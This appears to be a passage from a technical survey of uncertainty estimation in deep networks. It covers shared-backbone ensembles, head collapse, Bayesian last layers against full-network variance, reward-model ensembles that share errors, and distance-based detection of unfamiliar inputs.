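On ImageNet, z had 30 dimensions, and the trainable part of the epinet had one hidden layer of 50 units. Part of the fixed network took the image itself as input. On joint predictions of several labels, as in the rabbit–duck example, the network with the epinet beat an ensemble of 100 networks while having fewer parameters than two of them. Adding the epinet hardly changed the predictions for single images. These results are for ImageNet images, so we cannot tell from them whether the spread grows enough on unfamiliar ones.

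### Heads at different depths

Heads can also differ because they use different layers. Gillis and Trappenberg describe TreeNets, whose members share their early layers and then split into separate branches. An earlier split requires more parameters but makes the members more diverse. The latest possible split gives a last-layer ensemble, in which only the final layer is separate.

Kushibar, Campello and colleagues (2022), in *Layer Ensembles*, attached ten heads at successive depths of one network that outlines tumours and heart structures in medical images. The outlines of easy images tend to stabilise in the early layers, while those of hard images keep changing. Kushibar et al. measured the agreement between each head and the next with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. They used the area under the curve of these agreements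 as a score for the whole image.

On 176 test mammograms, the layer score had a correlation of 0.785 with the accuracy of the final outline. The variance across five separately trained networks did equally well, with a correlation of −0.785 (negative because more variance meant worse outlines). On heart scans from 160 patients, the layer score did better. Its correlation was 0.649, while the separate networks reached at most 0.433 in absolute value. Kushibar and colleagues left out the first three heads for mammograms and the first five for heart scans because this gave the best correlations, so the figures may be somewhat optimistic.

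The usual disagreement scores failed with these ten heads. Variance across heads, summed over the pixels, correlated at +0.62 with accuracy on mammograms, so images with more disagreement tended to have better outlines. The correlation for mutual information also had the wrong sign. Perhaps the crude outlines from early layers dominate these scores. A score that works for separately trained networks can rank images backwards when the heads are attached at different depths.

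### Committees of heads for molecules

*Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (Beck, Simko and colleagues, 2025) tested disagreement between last-layer heads under a clear distribution shift. The network, MACE, predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom, which otherwise requires slow quantum-mechanical calculations. It computes a representation of each atom's surroundings, from which several heads predict energies. The forces are calculated from how the energy changes when atoms move. The standard deviation across heads estimates the uncertainty.

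They trained the networks on simulated structures of a drug-like molecule at 300 K and tested them at 1200 K, where the molecule takes a much wider range of shapes. They divided the training data among the heads in two ways. In the disjoint version, each of eight heads got its own eighth of the data. In the overlapping version, each head got a random 80%, so any two heads shared about 80% of their examples. The baseline was a committee of separately trained networks.

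Disagreement was too small in absolute terms, so they multiplied it by a factor α calculated from a validation set:

α² = average of (error / disagreement)².

If every error were three times the disagreement, the scaling factor α would be 3. α was smallest for the separate networks, larger for the disjoint heads, and considerably larger for the overlapping heads, as expected, since heads trained on similar data differ less. After scaling, all three behaved similarly. The disjoint heads were slightly less accurate because each was trained on so few examples, especially when the whole training set was small.

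For forces, disagreement correlated well with error at 1200 K, and atoms with large force errors consistently had large disagreement. The heads did almost as well as the separate networks, despite sharing most of their weights.

The correlation was much weaker for energies, and all three committees were overconfident about the structures with the largest errors. At 300 K, disagreement barely correlated with energy error. On a second dataset of ten small molecules, the correlation was 0.37 for both the separate networks and the disjoint heads, and 0.29 for the overlapping heads. Since separate networks had the same problem, the shared backbone can't be the main cause. The training loss weighted forces 100 times as heavily as energies, which may have contributed, but Beck and colleagues did not test this.

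They then added eight heads to MACE-MP-0b, a large pretrained model for materials from across the periodic table, and froze everything else. The heads were trained on 8,000 structures, about 5% of the original data, and added less than 0.2% to the model's size. On new materials, force errors stayed close to the original model's and still correlated with disagreement between the heads. But the heads now occasionally disagreed little when the error was large, most noticeably on structures used to train the backbone but not the new heads. The shared representation had already been fitted to these structures, which made the heads agree even though their predictions could be wrong.

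### How heads collapse

Head collapse occurs when the heads converge to nearly the same function, so their disagreement vanishes. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) points out that linear classification heads on a frozen backbone all have the same representations, labels and training objective. The objective, cross-entropy, is convex for a linear head, so heads with different starting weights cannot get stuck in separate local minima. If the training representations vary in every direction, all heads move towards the same function, and longer training brings them closer together.

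Differences between the heads from random initialization survive only in directions that the training data don't use, and a penalty on large weights removes those too. Eventually every p_k equals p̄, and the mutual information is zero for all inputs, familiar or not. Adding more heads doesn't help if they are copies of each other. In an experiment with language-model heads, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) found that five diverse heads performed better than fifteen with identical settings.

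*Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis and Spadon, 2026) attributes collapse to the gradients that the heads share through the backbone. This can't be the whole explanation, because the heads also collapsed on frozen backbones, which receive no gradients. But joint training seems to make collapse worse. On images of handwritten digits, the variance of predictions across ordinary heads was 0.124 × 10⁻³ with a frozen backbone and 0.023 × 10⁻³ with joint training.

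### Diverse weights and diverse predictions

One remedy is to penalise heads for having similar weights. Gillis and Spadon added the squared cosine between the heads' weight vectors to the loss. On a frozen image classifier, the penalty raised the diversity of the weights from 0.037 to 0.981, where 0 means the vectors are parallel and 1 means they are perpendicular.

Heads with perpendicular weights can still make identical predictions. The weight vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, yet if every training image has a representation of the form (t, 0), both heads output t. They differ only on images whose representation has a nonzero second entry. With two-layer heads, even this difference can disappear, because the second layer can undo the effect of penalising similar weights in the first. In the digit experiment with two-layer heads, the penalty left the diversity of the heads'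 activations at 0.015, the same as without it.

The covariance last-layer ensemble therefore penalises similar activations. Each head first computes a short vector z_k(x) from φ(x), then uses it to predict the class. Let Z contain these vectors for N training images, with one row per image, the K heads side by side, and each column centred at zero. If every z_k has D entries, the penalty is

(1/KD) · ‖ZᵀZ/N − I‖²,

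where the double bars denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is zero if every activation has variance 1 and no two activations are correlated. Heads that compute the same thing have correlated activations, so the penalty pushes them apart on the training images themselves.

Gillis and Spadon compared the methods using ten heads or ten networks. They trained a small network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They used the other five classes as near-OOD inputs and photographs of house numbers as far-OOD inputs. The table gives prediction variance and ECE for familiar images. AUROC measures how well the uncertainty score detects unfamiliar ones. The single network's score is based on its highest class probability.

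| Method | Prediction variance (×10⁻³) | ECE | AUROC, near OOD | AUROC, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | – | 0.119 | 0.623 | 0.723 |
| Heads with perpendicular weights | 0.05 | 0.135 | 0.644 | 0.679 |
| Heads with covariance penalty | 9.3 | 0.090 | 0.591 | 0.605 |
| Deep ensemble | 22.1 | 0.035 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The covariance penalty recovered about two fifths of the deep ensemble's variance, although the fraction differed a lot between training runs. It also closed almost half of the gap in ECE without lowering accuracy. But detection of unfamiliar images got worse, and the single network's confidence was better than the covariance heads at detecting both kinds of unfamiliar image.

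The method worked better on stronger frozen backbones. On a ResNet-18 with 94% accuracy, it raised AUROC compared with perpendicular weights, from 0.843 to 0.858 for near-OOD inputs and from 0.892 to 0.912 for far-OOD inputs, and ECE fell from 0.044 to 0.008. But the original network's highest class probability detected OOD inputs about as well (0.859 and 0.909), and the distance to the nearest training examples did better than both (0.887 and 0.934).

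More diversity can make results worse. When Gillis and Spadon increased the penalty weight from 0.5 to 4, the heads became more diverse, but AUROC fell to 0.765 and 0.833, and ECE rose as high as 0.206. On digits, covariance heads had about twice the prediction variance of a deep ensemble, but were worse calibrated and worse at detecting far-OOD inputs. The penalty makes heads differ everywhere, although their disagreement is useful only where the data leave the answer open.

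### Orthonormal certificates

Orthonormal certificates, which Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2019, use linear units without any labels. Let the columns of a matrix C be K weight vectors. Training minimises

E‖Cᵀφ(x)‖² + λ‖CᵀC − I‖².

The first term makes the units output values near zero on the training data. The second keeps the weight vectors perpendicular and of length 1, because otherwise they would all shrink to zero or point the same way. Minimizing both terms finds directions in which the training representations barely vary. For a new input, a large ‖Cᵀφ(x)‖ is supposed to mean that the input is unfamiliar.

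Gillis and Spadon regard certificates as a special kind of last-layer ensemble. On their small network, the score had an AUROC of 0.454 for near-OOD inputs, slightly worse than chance. For house numbers the AUROC was 0.223, meaning that a familiar image scored higher than a house number 78% of the time.

The score can invert like this because it depends on both the direction and the length of φ(x). Suppose the familiar data lie along the first axis and there is one certificate, (0, 1). A familiar image with φ(x) = (10, 0.5) gets a score of 0.5, and an unfamiliar one with φ(x) = (0.3, 0.3) gets only 0.3, although its φ(x) points in a very different direction. Dividing each score by the length of φ(x) gives about 0.05 for the familiar image and 0.71 for the unfamiliar one.

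This direction score raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.16 to 0.18 on all four backbones that Gillis and Spadon tested. It also raised far-OOD AUROC on three of them, but on the fourth, far-OOD AUROC fell from 0.794 to 0.300 because the useful information was in the length. Gillis and Spadon propose standardising the two scores and taking the larger, and write that this never inverts. Their results contradict this, since the combined score's far-OOD AUROC on the small network is 0.389, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

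The number of certificates also matters. On digits, where φ(x) had 128 entries, 32 certificates worked best, while 128 gave AUROCs of 0.139 and 0.044, which means that familiar inputs usually scored higher than unfamiliar ones. With 128 perpendicular vectors of length 1, ‖Cᵀφ(x)‖ equals the length of φ(x), so the score does not depend on its direction. Ordinary classification heads also rank inputs backwards if the score is the size of their outputs, presumably because training makes these outputs large for familiar images. Detecting an inverted ranking requires a test with inputs known to be unfamiliar, and the result may differ for another kind of unfamiliar input.

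### When all heads share an error

The error of head k is b + d_k, where b is the average error of all heads and d_k is the head's deviation from that average. Disagreement between heads depends only on the d_k, not on b. For example, if a patient stays ten days and three heads predict 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 days, the standard deviation of the predictions is about 0.1 days, but their average is five days too low.

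Five heads that are each wrong 10% of the time would all be wrong together in one case in 100,000 if their errors were independent, and in one case in ten if they always made the same mistakes. Heads on a shared representation are probably much closer to the second situation. For example, every head can learn the pattern that caused Carla's false alarm, and resampling the patients won't remove that pattern. If all the labels follow the same mistaken rule, the heads will agree on that too.

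Beck and colleagues demonstrated this by leaving ethanol, paracetamol or uracil out of the training data and testing on the missing molecule. In each case, the scaled disagreement was too small for most predictions. The problem was worst for the carbon atoms in uracil's ring. Several training molecules contained carbon rings, so these atoms resembled atoms in the training data and the heads agreed. But uracil was the only molecule in the dataset with nitrogen atoms in its ring, which probably explains the large errors. The scaling factor couldn't correct for this because it came from validation data on the other nine molecules. The separately trained networks were also overconfident.

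Separately trained networks can share errors in other fields too. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of networks for data in which the connections between points matter, such as road-traffic measurements. The members had different weights but computed nearly the same function. They still agreed under covariate shift, even as their errors grew, and the ensemble improved the log loss by less than 3%.

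Disagreement between heads sets a minimum error for at least one of them. If one head predicts a stay of four days and another predicts ten, at least one is wrong by three days or more, whatever the true answer is. Agreement provides no such bound. It shows only that this training procedure leads to similar answers from this representation, and a different head might fit the same data equally well and disagree. One can search for such a head directly by training it to disagree, but finding errors in the labels requires better labels.

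## What sharing the representation does to the uncertainty estimate

All heads on a frozen backbone use the same features φ(x). Differences between their predictions can reflect uncertainty about how to weight those features, but not about which features the network should have learned. Critics conclude that such heads miss this second part of the epistemic uncertainty, while defenders reply that it hardly matters in practice. Most of the dispute is about the Bayesian last layer, which replaces a finite set of heads with a formula.

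### The Bayesian last layer

A Bayesian last layer treats the weights of a linear head as uncertain and everything before them as fixed. Before training, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 (the prior). If the outcomes have noise variance σ², Bayes' rule then gives the weights a normal distribution with covariance

Σ = (ΦᵀΦ/σ² + I)⁻¹,

where the rows of Φ are again the training representations. The variance of the head's output at x is

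φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x).

The formula gives the same spread as infinitely many linear heads with random priors and suitably perturbed labels, without training any of them. Σ has only one row and one column per feature.

Suppose φ(x) has two entries, all 100 training X-rays have φ(x) = (1, 0), and σ² is 1. Then ΦᵀΦ has 100 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere, so Σ has 1/101 and 1 on its diagonal. A new X-ray with φ(x) = (1, 0) gets a variance of about 0.01, and one with φ(x) = (0, 1) gets a variance of 1. The higher variance is sensible if the second X-ray shows something that never occurred in training. But the backbone might also map an image from an unfamiliar scanner to (1, 0), and that image would also get a variance of about 0.01. Collecting 10,000 familiar X-rays would lower its variance to about 0.0001, although none of them contains information about the new scanner.

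For classifiers, the exact distribution of the weights has no simple formula. Last-layer Laplace approximates it with a normal distribution centred on the trained weights, whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the loss. With two classes, a training image with predicted probability p counts as p(1 − p) observations, so a hundred images with p = 0.5 count as 25, and a hundred with p = 0.99 count as about one. The variance v then pulls the predicted probability towards 0.5. A common approximation divides m, the score that the network would normally convert into a probability, by √(1 + πv/8) before converting it. A score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 when v is 0, and 0.79 when v is 10.

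### Letting the earlier weights vary

A fuller treatment lets every weight in the network vary a little. Write θ for all the weights and θ̂ for their trained values. For small changes, the output is approximately

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ̂) + ∇f(x) · (θ − θ̂),

where ∇f(x) lists how fast the output changes with each weight. This is a linear model, so the variance formula still applies, with ∇f(x) in place of φ(x). For the weights of the last layer, the entries of ∇f(x) are just φ(x). The entries for the earlier layers are new information.

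A tiny network shows what they can add. It has two inputs, one hidden value h = v₁x₁ + v₂x₂, and the output w · h. After training, v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0 and w = 1. All 100 training images have x = (1, 0), and a new image has x = (1, 5). Since h is 1 for both, a Bayesian last layer gives both a variance of 0.01. The gradient of the output with respect to (w, v₁, v₂) is (1, 1, 0) for a training image and (1, 1, 5) for the new one. Treating all the weights as uncertain leaves the variance at 0.01 for the training image but raises it to 25.01 for the new one. The second input was always zero in training, so the data don't determine v₂, and the output for the new image depends heavily on it.

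The critics are right in principle, because with the same prior and noise, the variance from all the weights is never smaller than the variance from the last layer alone, and can be much larger. Whether the extra variance improves uncertainty estimates in real networks is an empirical question, and two papers at the same 2026 conference reached opposite conclusions.

### What a theory of random networks can show

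Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) argue in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* that the last layer is enough. They compare two kernels, which measure how similar two inputs are under a model. The conjugate kernel, φ(x) · φ(x′), is for the last layer, and the neural tangent kernel, ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′), is for the full network. They judge the kernels by Bayes free energy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the training outcomes under the prior, where lower is better.

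Their theorem covers networks with random, untrained weights, as the number of training examples and the number of units per layer go to infinity in a fixed ratio. If the layers are very wide compared with the number of examples, both kernels can, with the right regularisation, reach the lowest possible free energy, about 1.42 per example. If there are far more examples than units, only the full network's kernel can reach it, and the last layer's free energy grows without limit as the assumed noise goes to zero. Having far more examples than units is common. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048 features in its last layer and over 600 ImageNet training images for each of them.

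A likely reason is that a linear head with 2,048 weights can't reproduce a million arbitrary outcomes exactly, and any mismatch is nearly impossible under a model that assumes almost no noise. The theorem draws the outcomes at random, independently of the inputs, and assumes that the inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other, so none resembles another. Most importantly, feature collapse comes from training, when a network learns to ignore some differences between inputs. A theory of random, untrained networks therefore can't show whether a trained backbone still distinguishes the two hospitals' scanners.

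Wilson and colleagues therefore also trained small networks and tracked the free energy. The last layer's started out much higher than the full network's and ended up lower. They take this as evidence that the last layer's disadvantage is an artefact of random weights. But the formula makes this outcome inevitable. Apart from constants, the free energy is

½ rᵀ(K + τI)⁻¹r + ½ log det(K + τI),

where K contains the kernel values for all pairs of training examples, τ is the noise variance, and r contains the network's errors on the training data. Training drives r towards zero, which leaves only the determinant. The full network's K is the last layer's K plus a contribution from the earlier layers, and that contribution can't lower the determinant. Once the training errors vanish, the last layer has to come out at least as well on any data. A model with no uncertainty at all, with K = 0, would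 score better still. So the comparison after training isn't evidence that the last layer gives accurate uncertainty on new inputs.

### Last layer against full network in experiments

The experiments are stronger evidence. Wilson and colleagues add random noise to the trained weights, then run gradient descent on the linear model until it again fits the training data or, for classification, the trained network's own outputs. Repeating this gives a set of models whose spread is the uncertainty estimate. The last-layer version varies only the last layer's weights and keeps the same network and algorithm, so the two versions are directly comparable.

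The last-layer version usually has more training examples than weights, so perfect optimisation could make all the heads identical. It works because the heads keep their random starting weights in the many directions where trained representations barely vary. The method therefore relies on stopping training before the heads become identical.

The last layer had a better average log likelihood than the full network on seven of nine regression datasets, though most differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The language test used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The last layer's variance separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.823 (standard deviation 0.025 over five runs), compared with 0.842 (0.015) for the full network. The last layer needed 16 minutes and 21 GB of memory, while the full network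 needed two and a half hours and 71 GB. This test did not include unfamiliar text.

Another test, on image classifiers, measured how well the scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the network classified correctly. The table gives the AUROC for ResNet-50, using either the variance of the top class's probability or the mutual information as the score.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Score | Last layer | Full network | Deep ensemble |
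|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Variance | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | Mutual information | 0.900 | 0.907 | 0.919 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Variance | 0.838 | 0.792 | 0.797 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | Mutual information | 0.878 | 0.887 | 0.891 |
| ImageNet / plants | Variance | 0.773 | 0.796 | – |
| ImageNet / plants | Mutual information | 0.918 | 0.895 | – |

On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, whether the last layer or the full network does better depends on the score. The choice of score also matters more than the choice of weights, since switching to mutual information raises the last layer's AUROC on ImageNet by 0.145. With variance as the score, the full network was better at detecting unfamiliar images in six of the paper's eight combinations of network and dataset, while the last layer was better at detecting errors on familiar images in five. Critics of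 the last layer would predict this pattern, but it is faint, with average differences of only about 1%.

These experiments mostly test whether the variance ranks inputs correctly. AUROC ignores the variance's scale, and for the regression datasets Wilson and colleagues rescaled each method's variance using validation data. The experiments therefore don't test the critics' main complaint, that the last layer's raw variance is too small.

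### A wider prior from the earlier layers

That complaint comes from Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*. Computing with the full gradients is expensive, so they approximate the earlier layers' part of ∇f(x) by a linear function of the representation, Aφ(x), and fit the matrix A to the training data. The variance becomes

φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ/σ² + (I + AᵀA)⁻¹)⁻¹φ(x).

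Only the prior covariance of the last layer's weights changes, from I to I + AᵀA. The new variance is provably never smaller than that of the plain last layer, and it increases mostly where there is little training data. Suppose the prior variance along one feature rises from 1 to 4, with unit noise. If a single training example has that feature, the output variance rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If a hundred examples have it, the variance stays at about 0.01.

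The formula still depends on x only through φ(x). In the tiny network above, it gives the new image a variance of 0.01, the same as for the training images, whereas the full gradients give 25.01. The method can increase the uncertainty along features the representation contains, but it can't recover an input the representation dropped.

It still clearly improved on the plain last layer in their benchmarks. The log loss was lower on all five regression datasets. When a network trained on red wines was tested on both red and white ones, the AUROC for telling them apart rose from 0.88 to 0.96. In the hardest version of a task where an agent must find an action that gives a high reward only in rare situations, the agent's total loss relative to random play fell from 55.8 to 21.8. Using 40% of the training data to compute the regression variances made almost no difference.

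None of these benchmarks includes the full-network variance that the method approximates, so they don't show that the earlier layers cause the gains. Results from one competitor, a variational last layer, suggest that they don't. It learns a distribution over the last layer's weights during training and doesn't use the earlier layers' gradients, yet it reached 0.95 on the wines and 24.4 in the hardest exploration task, though the second number comes from an earlier paper and may reflect other differences in training. Much of the plain last layer's weakness may therefore come from how developers set its prior and fit its distribution. Giving the plain last layer a wider prior, tuned on validation data, would be a good control.

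The two papers contradict each other less than it seems. The last layer's variance can be too small and still rank inputs in nearly the right order. Only the order matters to someone who rejects the most uncertain tenth of X-rays. An exploring agent that draws possible rewards from the distribution also needs the right scale, because it rarely tries an action whose distribution is too narrow. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues keep the prior variance at 1 in their theorem and measure several outcomes that depend on scale, whereas Wilson and colleagues rescale the variance or use measures that don't depend on its scale.

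### Comparisons with deep ensembles

Both papers consider only small changes to the weights of one trained network, whereas the members of a deep ensemble start from different weights and can learn different features. Uncertainty about the features can therefore mean either how much the output changes if the existing features shift slightly, or how much it would change if the network had learned other features. Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features and not from the features themselves, but their comparison of kernels supports this only for small shifts in the features.

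In their image tests with ResNet-50, when the score was mutual information, the deep ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than the last layer on all three datasets where they ran it. With variance as the score, it did worse than the last layer on CIFAR-100. The gains were usually one or two percentage points, though on photographs of house numbers the ensemble's AUROC was 0.957, compared with 0.906 for the last layer. For CIFAR-10, they report about 48 hours of computing time for the ensemble and 34 seconds for the last layer.

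Ensembles also had a lower log loss than the plain last layer on four of the five regression datasets in Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues' benchmarks. But averaging several networks' predictions often improves accuracy, which lowers log loss even if the uncertainty estimate is no better. The difference therefore doesn't measure what the last layer's variance leaves out. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.80 with a standard error of 0.20, which is too imprecise to support any conclusion.

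The committees of heads for molecules also came close to separate networks, once Beck and colleagues had rescaled their disagreement.

### Reward models from five pretrainings

An older experiment on language models measured how much uncertainty the estimate misses because of a shared starting point. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to choose the best of several answers or to train the language model, and both uses favour answers whose scores are too high.

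In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing factually accurate summaries of news articles.

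On held-out data from the training distribution, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, they predicted people's preferences between Reddit summaries with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when one reward model chose the best of many answers, the others scored its choice clearly higher if they shared its pretraining, and this gap persisted in larger models. Two models with different pretraining picked different winners among 16 answers more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for assistant answers.

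Suppose the pretraining seed contributes a variance of 3 to a reward model's error and the fine-tuning seed contributes 1, for a total of 4. If an ensemble's five models share the same pretraining, they differ only through fine-tuning, so estimating the variance from their disagreement gives 1 instead of 4. Averaging them leaves an error variance of 3 + 1/5 = 3.2. If the five models were pretrained separately, their disagreement would reflect the full variance of 4, and averaging them would reduce the error variance to 4/5 = 0.8.

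The real gains from separate pretraining were smaller. At the largest model size, Eisenstein and colleagues used reward models to choose among sampled Reddit summaries, then compared the chosen summaries with ordinary outputs. The chosen summary was rated better 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared pretraining, and 90% with five pretrained separately. These ratings came from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, which may share some of the smaller models' errors. When the judge was a language model that had not been trained on those preferences, the separately pretrained ensemble again did better on the Reddit task, but there was no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for assistant answers.

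Ensemble members that were pretrained separately still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues used the ensemble's average score to train an assistant, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%. Training with a single member had the same effect for three of the five members. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so the preference for lists had no obvious source in the data. In the Reddit task, summaries became twice as long, whereas training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and left them with fewer numbers. All members rewarded these changes, so the errors did not show up as disagreement between them.

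In this experiment, fine-tuning changed the backbones as well as the heads. Heads that share a frozen backbone have less freedom to differ, so their agreement is probably at least as misleading. The experiment dates from 2023 and used models of up to three billion parameters, so its exact percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

### Reward heads on one backbone

Pretraining a large model five times usually takes too much compute. Eisenstein and colleagues describe later work that reduces the compute needed for reward ensembles by using low-rank adaptation, where each member adds small trained matrices to a common network. They note that this work considered only ensembles whose members share the same pretraining. A multi-head reward model needs the least compute. Its head k scores the answer y to the prompt x as w_k · φ(x, y).

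Such heads can give the same answer different scores for a reason unrelated to its quality. The training data record only which of two answers to the same prompt people preferred, so the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Suppose two answers have representations (3, 0.2) and (3, 0.6), where the first entry describes the prompt. A head with weights (1, 5) gives them 4 and 6, and a head with weights (2, 5) gives them 7 and 9. The heads differ by three points on each answer, but both score the second answer two points higher. Eisenstein and colleagues removed this offset between heads by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero. Without it, the lowest or median score in an ensemble would be meaningless.

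Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured how much these offsets matter. They trained ten reward models independently in the same way and compared their scores for the same answers on a scale from 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the variance across models averaged 4.71 for the better answer's score, but only 0.09 for the difference between the better and worse answers' scores. On ordinary chat prompts, the variances were 4.22 and 2.37. Disagreement about absolute scores is therefore nearly uninformative for reasoning answers, and disagreement about differences is the better measure for choosing between answers.

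They propose using the covariance of these errors to limit how far training moves a language model towards answers with uncertain rewards. In a simulation with three possible answers, ignoring the variance made the result worse than the starting point in 39% of trials, and using it reduced this to 0.15%. Their theorem assumes that the reward errors are normally distributed with no systematic bias. The shared preference for lists violates that assumption, so a penalty based on disagreement would do little to stop training from moving the language model towards lists.

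## Detecting unfamiliar inputs from the representation

Heads that share an error can agree about an input unlike anything in their training data. Measuring how far the input's representation φ(x) lies from the training representations is a more direct way to detect such an input. These scores require no examples of unfamiliar inputs, and developers can compute most of them from a frozen backbone.

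### Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours

Plain distance is a poor measure, because representations vary much more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this. Let μ_c be the average representation of the training images in class c, and Σ the covariance of the representations around their class averages. The score is

min_c (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c).

The squared Mahalanobis distance divides the squared deviation along each principal direction of Σ by the variance in that direction and adds up the results. If the variance is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, a deviation of 10 in the first adds 1 to the score, while a deviation of 1 in the second adds 100. Directions in which the training data barely vary therefore dominate the score, and orthonormal certificates depend on the same kind of direction. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025),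 in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, found that these directions supplied most of the useful signal in one pretrained image model. The number of directions needed varied widely among other models.

The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single normal distribution, fitted to all the training data, from the plain Mahalanobis distance. In a direction unrelated to the classes, the two distances are equal and cancel. If the odd contrast in Ben's X-ray moves φ(x) only in such a direction, the plain distance flags his image and the relative distance does not. Janiak and colleagues found that the relative distance was better at detecting photographs of new kinds of object for most of the models they tested.

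A nearest-neighbour score is the distance from φ(x) to its k-th closest training representation. It doesn't assume that classes form bell-shaped clusters, but it requires storing the training representations. Janiak and colleagues measured FPR@95, the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Averaged over twelve ImageNet classifiers and five unfamiliar datasets, FPR@95 was 40.1% for nearest neighbours and 52.7% for the highest class probability. The nearest-neighbour figure ranged from 30.1% to 50.0% across classifiers, so the choice of classifier mattered more than the choice between these two scores.

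### DDU and SNGP

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, proposed a density score known as DDU. After training the classifier, they fit one normal distribution to the representations of each class, with its own mean and covariance. The density of a new representation is

q(φ(x)) = Σ_c π_c N(φ(x); μ_c, Σ_c),

where π_c is the share of training images in class c. A low density means high epistemic uncertainty. The ordinary classification head stays in place, and its entropy measures aleatoric uncertainty where the density is high. In the X-ray example, Ana's image should have high density and high entropy, and Ben's low density and low entropy. Carla's image has high density and low entropy, so neither number warns the staff.

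Separating the two uncertainties helped when Mukhoti and colleagues used networks to select handwritten digits for labelling. The pool contained 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Selecting by density led to 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while selecting by entropy never got beyond about 50%, because ambiguous digits have high entropy however many of them the network has been trained on.

DDU detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.979 when the familiar images were CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones were house numbers. Entropy scored 0.944 and an ensemble of five networks scored 0.977. All three results were much higher than those on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that an ImageNet classifier assigns to a wrong class with high confidence. DDU scored 0.594 on that set with a ResNet-50, compared with 0.507 for entropy and 0.555 for the mutual information of three networks.

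SNGP, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, puts the distance into the head itself. It replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process, whose outputs for two inputs are correlated according to

k(x, x′) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖² / 2ℓ²),

where ℓ sets how quickly the correlation fades with distance. To keep computation manageable, SNGP passes φ(x) through a fixed random layer that approximates this kernel, and uses a Bayesian last layer on the result.

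The kernel changes which inputs have high uncertainty. Suppose φ(x) is a single number, 50 training images have φ = −5 and 50 have φ = 5, and a new image has φ = 0. With unit prior and noise variances, an ordinary Bayesian last layer with a constant term gives the training images a variance of 0.02 and the new image 0.01, so its variance is lowest in the empty region between the clusters. A Gaussian process with ℓ = 1 also gives the training images about 0.02, but it gives the new image almost 1, the full prior variance.

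### Feature collapse and the two-sided Lipschitz condition

All these scores fail where feature collapse has merged unfamiliar inputs with familiar ones, so DDU and SNGP also constrain the backbone during training. The aim is a two-sided Lipschitz condition,

L₁‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − x′‖,

for all pairs of inputs and some positive L₁ and L₂. The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps.

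Residual connections provide the lower bound. A residual block outputs x + r(x), a copy of its input plus a learned change. If r stretches distances by a factor of at most c, with c < 1, the block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − c and 1 + c. Spectral normalisation limits c by rescaling each weight matrix according to its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. Without the residual connection, spectral normalisation gives only the upper bound, and even a layer that outputs zero for every image satisfies that.

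The guarantee is weak for deep networks. With c = 0.5 and 16 blocks, the number in a ResNet-50, the lower factor is 0.5¹⁶, or about 0.000015, and the upper factor is about 660. The lower bound also can't hold for every possible image. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has about 150,000 numbers, while a ResNet-50's representation has 2,048, and any continuous function from so many dimensions to so few must give some different images the same representation.

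Even where the condition holds, it preserves distances between pixel values. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2022), Postels, Segu and colleagues consider these distances meaningless for images. Shifting an X-ray sideways by a few pixels can change more pixel values than adding a small tumour.

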